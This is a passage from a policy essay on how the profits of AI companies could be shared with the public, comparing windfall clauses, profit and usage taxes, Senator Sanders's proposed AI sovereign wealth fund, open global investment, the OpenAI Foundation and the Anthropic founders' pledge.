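*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the company's managers would probably choose how to spend the money the clause takes. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and the clause takes half its profit. The executive's share of the profit falls from 10% to 5%, but they may now decide how to spend the half taken by the clause on causes that count as benefiting humanity. For someone with strong political interests, that could be worth more than the money they gave up. Rival executives would then have even more reason to race to be first, because the winner would control a vast charitable budget.

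One reply is that the original proposals would send the money to a trust that the company does not control. The essay counters that no company seems to have set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. It favors solutions that name the recipients in advance, such as paying everyone in the world an equal amount of cash, which would leave managers with nothing to decide.

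Investors might also avoid companies that had signed, because a rival that kept all its profits would be a better investment. Paying in shares instead of cash would not solve this problem, since the recipients would still get part of the profits that would otherwise go to investors.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They defend the clause because a single company can adopt it without waiting for legislation, and because it can send money across borders, which governments seldom do with their taxes. A company's payments under the clause could also shrink if its taxes rose too high.

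OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and promised anything above that to the non-profit that controlled the company. When it restructured in 2025, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares, before it had ever made an annual profit. The people and regulators who could have insisted on the limit agreed to remove it, so OpenAI did not have to break the promise or hide any money.

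### What became of the Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust began as a plan for where AI companies would send the money they shared. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the trust's aim as a global safety net, open to everyone, for people who lose work to AI.

The Windfall Trust has since become a policy organisation. It published a collection of other people's proposals. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers the collection as a starting point for governments that have no plan for large job losses. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the trust one of 14 grants, to run working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. The grants total $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The trust may help governments design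 a fund, but it has no windfall profits to distribute.

### Taxes on profit and on usage

Governments already tax AI companies' profits, at 21% in the United States. They could add a higher rate for profits above some level, and the tax authority could enforce it without winning a contract case. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026). Anthropic's own proposals depend on how much AI damages employment, with separate responses for US unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. The company proposes permanent support, such as a basic income, only at the "unprecedented" level. US unemployment was 4.3% at the time.

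A profit tax brings in little from a company that spends all its income on data centres. A tax on usage would raise money from the first sale, and the company could not reduce it by moving profits to a tax haven. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that the government might take about 3% of what an AI company earns each time somebody uses a model. On Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in April 2026, a 3% tax would have raised $900 million a year.

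A usage tax has other weaknesses. Customers, including universities and small companies looking for drugs, would probably pay part of it through higher prices. They could avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Unless the tax also covered internal use, a developer that used its best model privately to find drugs would owe nothing on that work, because it would make no sale. This would give developers one more reason to keep their best models for themselves.

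Developers are paying for some of the research on how to tax them. OpenAI's August grants included one to the Tax Foundation, an American research group, to study how AI will change government revenue and compare ways of taxing AI. The Tax Foundation will not report until 2027. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to pay for research and trials of windfall taxes and of shifting taxation from labour to capital, according to Jobbi's *OpenAI Foundation commits 250 million to economic futures initiative*.

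### Public wealth funds

A government can also own part of an AI company. Norway invests its oil money in a fund worth more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill that would create such a fund from shares in large American AI companies. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would pay no cash but would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned 50% of the company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion, so an investor with a 10% stake would then own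 5%.

The bill tries to stop companies from avoiding its requirements in obvious ways. A company that underpaid would have to raise the government's holding to 60%. One that moved its headquarters abroad but kept its managers and a significant part of its business in the United States would still count as American. A company that later issued more shares, for example to its employees, would have to issue the same number to the government.

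The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 per American. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. A 5% payout from $7 trillion would require $350 billion a year in dividends. Because other shareholders would own the other half of the companies, total dividends would have to be $700 billion a year, which the companies could not pay now.

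In an interview with AP, Sanders said that the public would lose nothing if the AI boom ended, because it would have paid nothing for the shares (AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026)). The public would not lose any purchase money, but people who had come to depend on the annual payment would lose income.

Unlike a tax, the bill would also give the public control. A seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need some support from other shareholders to pass one.

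In practice, politicians would have that control. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate. No more than four of the seven could come from one party. The government, which can already order a company to switch off its models, would also have people on the company's board.

The bill would ban AI companies from running, owning shares in or entering joint ventures with any other kind of business, and its list of AI businesses does not include drug development. Anthropic would apparently have to give up its muscular dystrophy programmes, and Alphabet would have to separate its leading AI models from Isomorphic. This would separate ownership of strong AI from ownership of cures more effectively than any other proposal here. It would also leave the public fund with no share of the cures, because the fund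 would own only the AI business.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, and his administration has already taken holdings in companies including Intel. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 that would distribute cash to citizens, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*. Sanders thinks the fund does not go far enough, because the public also needs to be able to refuse harmful developments.

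In Britain, the think tank IPPR wants the government to return any windfall from its own AI investments to the public. A government that buys shares can lose the money it spends. Prospect notes that economists on the left and right have the same worry about a US fund, since the government already runs a deficit and would have to borrow to invest.

Owning shares could also give a government mixed motives. If it owned part of a developer that held the patent on a cure for a lung disease, it would profit from a high price but also have to pay that price through its health programmes. Its stake might also make it slower to issue a compulsory licence to a competitor.

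### A share of university patents

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that the government should get half of what universities earn from patents on research it has funded. Under current law, universities must share that income with the inventors and spend the rest on research or education.

The University of California, Los Angeles and its partners sold their royalty rights in the prostate cancer drug Xtandi for $1.14 billion in 2016, so the government's half would have been $570 million. Few university patents earn nearly that much, and any money the government took would otherwise have gone to the inventors or to more research.

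Israel has a milder version for companies. A company that develops a product with a government grant pays the government a few per cent of its sales until it has repaid the grant with interest, and pays nothing if the product fails.

Neither arrangement would apply to a drug that a developer found with its own money. Universities could also avoid a claim on royalties by asking a licensee to fund a laboratory instead of paying royalties. A share of patent income is almost the opposite of march-in rights, because it gives the public a return on research it paid for but no say over the drug's price.

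### Letting the whole world invest

American taxes and shareholdings do little for people in other countries. If the Sanders fund managed to pay out $350 billion a year, that would be about $1,000 for each American, but only about $43 per person if it were split among everyone in the world.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests letting people, investment funds and governments anywhere buy shares in the private company or companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The companies would build it under a legal framework set by their home government. Countries that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The plan uses existing company law and stock markets, so it could start sooner than a new international organisation.

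This proposal doesn't require anyone to give anything away, which makes it easier for companies to accept. But it is less useful to people with no savings, who would miss gains such as the $9,000 made by investing $1,000 in a company that grows tenfold. Governments or charities could buy shares for the poor, but this would be expensive. Ten per cent of Anthropic would cost nearly $100 billion at its recent valuation of $965 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world.

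Foreign shareholders would also depend on the company's home government, which could tax their dividends, restrict their votes or take over the company in an emergency. Their best protection would be that a government that did these things would lose the trust of investors everywhere.

### Sharing with other countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, describes three things that developers and rich countries could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training; access to finished AI systems; and some of the money that AI earns.

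Sharing money, access to a model, or a copy of the model affects power in different ways. Money is the most flexible, but the recipient still has to buy AI and drugs from whoever sells them. Access to a model gives a country's scientists a tool they can use immediately, but the developer or its government can withdraw it, as other countries discovered when Anthropic's two best models went offline in June 2026. A country with its own computers and its own copy of a model would not lose access this way. But it could also let people use the model for harmful purposes, such as designing a pathogen, and nobody could easily stop them.

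Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that a technology as important as AI will need a mix of approaches, including open research and models, free access, public services and international coordination, but they leave the details to others.

Countries launched a fund in 2025 under the UN's biodiversity treaty that offers a small preview of how profit sharing could work. Companies that profit from digital records of genes, including drug makers, are supposed to pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At the revenue rate, a drug company with sales of $50 billion would owe $50 million. AI drug discovery uses a great deal of genetic data, so the fund could in principle collect from the companies that do it. But payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory, and a company that declines a voluntary payment risks little more than embarrassment.

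### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company. The stake was worth about $130 billion, and the foundation promised to spend $25 billion, according to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026). The foundation said the money would go first to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

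The foundation has been slow to spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion of the $25 billion, and in May it committed $250 million of that to helping people through economic change. At $1 billion a year, spending the full sum would take 25 years. The foundation did not set a deadline, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so how much it can give depends on OpenAI's success.

The foundation can also appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, which gives it far more influence than an ordinary shareholder with 26%. But most of the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the directors largely oversee themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the foundation as a charity and could take it to court, but the public cannot vote for its directors.

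The foundation could greatly improve access to medicines by funding drug trials. At about $2 billion for each success, the whole $25 billion would produce around 12 approved drugs. The foundation could let any qualified manufacturer make them, or require any company it funds to do so. Patients would then no longer depend on a single owner for these drugs, and OpenAI's business would not have to give up a patent.

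### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the $965 billion valuation, a founder who owned 1% would give away about $7.7 billion and keep $1.9 billion.

Anthropic's founders could give away all but one of their shares and still hold a majority of the vote on most matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement in its coverage of the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. On almost everything else, the founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a company of their own. They lose that vote only if fewer than three of them remain in that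 company for 90 days.

A charity that received the founders' shares could become very rich and still have almost no influence over what Anthropic does. Anyone in the world who can open a brokerage account may also be able to buy shares, much as Bostrom proposes, but those shares will give them a claim on Anthropic's profits and very little say in its decisions.

The founders can reasonably argue that ordinary shareholders might push the company to release a dangerous model early or charge as much as possible for a cure, and that a founder who has promised away most of the profit has less reason to do either. The trust can also deprive the founders of their majority support on the board if it disagrees with them. But outsiders must rely on the judgement of a few people they did not choose, and shareholders can amend the trust's powers. The founders also decide when to give and to whom. Critics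 raised the same objection to letting managers spend a windfall.

### Money, control or both

The table asks the same questions of each arrangement. The last column shows whether outsiders would get money, control over the company, or both.

| Tool | Who pays, and when | Who receives it | Who could enforce it | Likely way out | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A company that signed, once profit passes 0.1% of world output | A trust or charities | The other party to the contract | Break the promise or sell the technology | Money |
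| Profit tax | Companies with taxable profits | Governments | Tax authorities | Shift profits abroad | Money |
| Usage tax | Developers and their customers, on each sale | Governments | Tax authorities | Use the model in-house | Money |
| Sanders's fund | Large AI companies, in new shares | Americans | The US Treasury | Lobby against the bill | Both |
| Share of patent income | Universities, when a patent earns money | The government | The agency that funded the research | Use private funding | Money |
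| Open global investment | Investors, when they buy shares | Those investors | Courts | Sell shares with few votes | Money, and control if the shares carry votes |
| International benefit-sharing | Developers or rich countries, when they agree to | Poorer countries | Usually nobody | Stop taking part | Money or access, and some independence if countries run their own models |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, when it makes grants | Its chosen causes | Two attorneys general | Spend slowly | Money |
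| Anthropic founders' pledge | The founders, when they give | Their chosen causes | Mostly the founders | Give late | Money |

Most of these tools share only money, which can leave the owner of a cure in a strong position. Suppose the developer that owns the lung cure pays a windfall tax, and a health ministry uses the revenue to buy the drug. More patients get treated, but some of the tax goes back to the developer, which still sets the price. The ministry would get more for its money if it could also threaten to license a competitor.

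Shared control doesn't guarantee a better result. The Sanders commission might hold back a useful model to protect jobs, or favour the president's allies. A country that mainly wants one medicine may therefore be better off with a licence to make it than with a seat on the developer's board.
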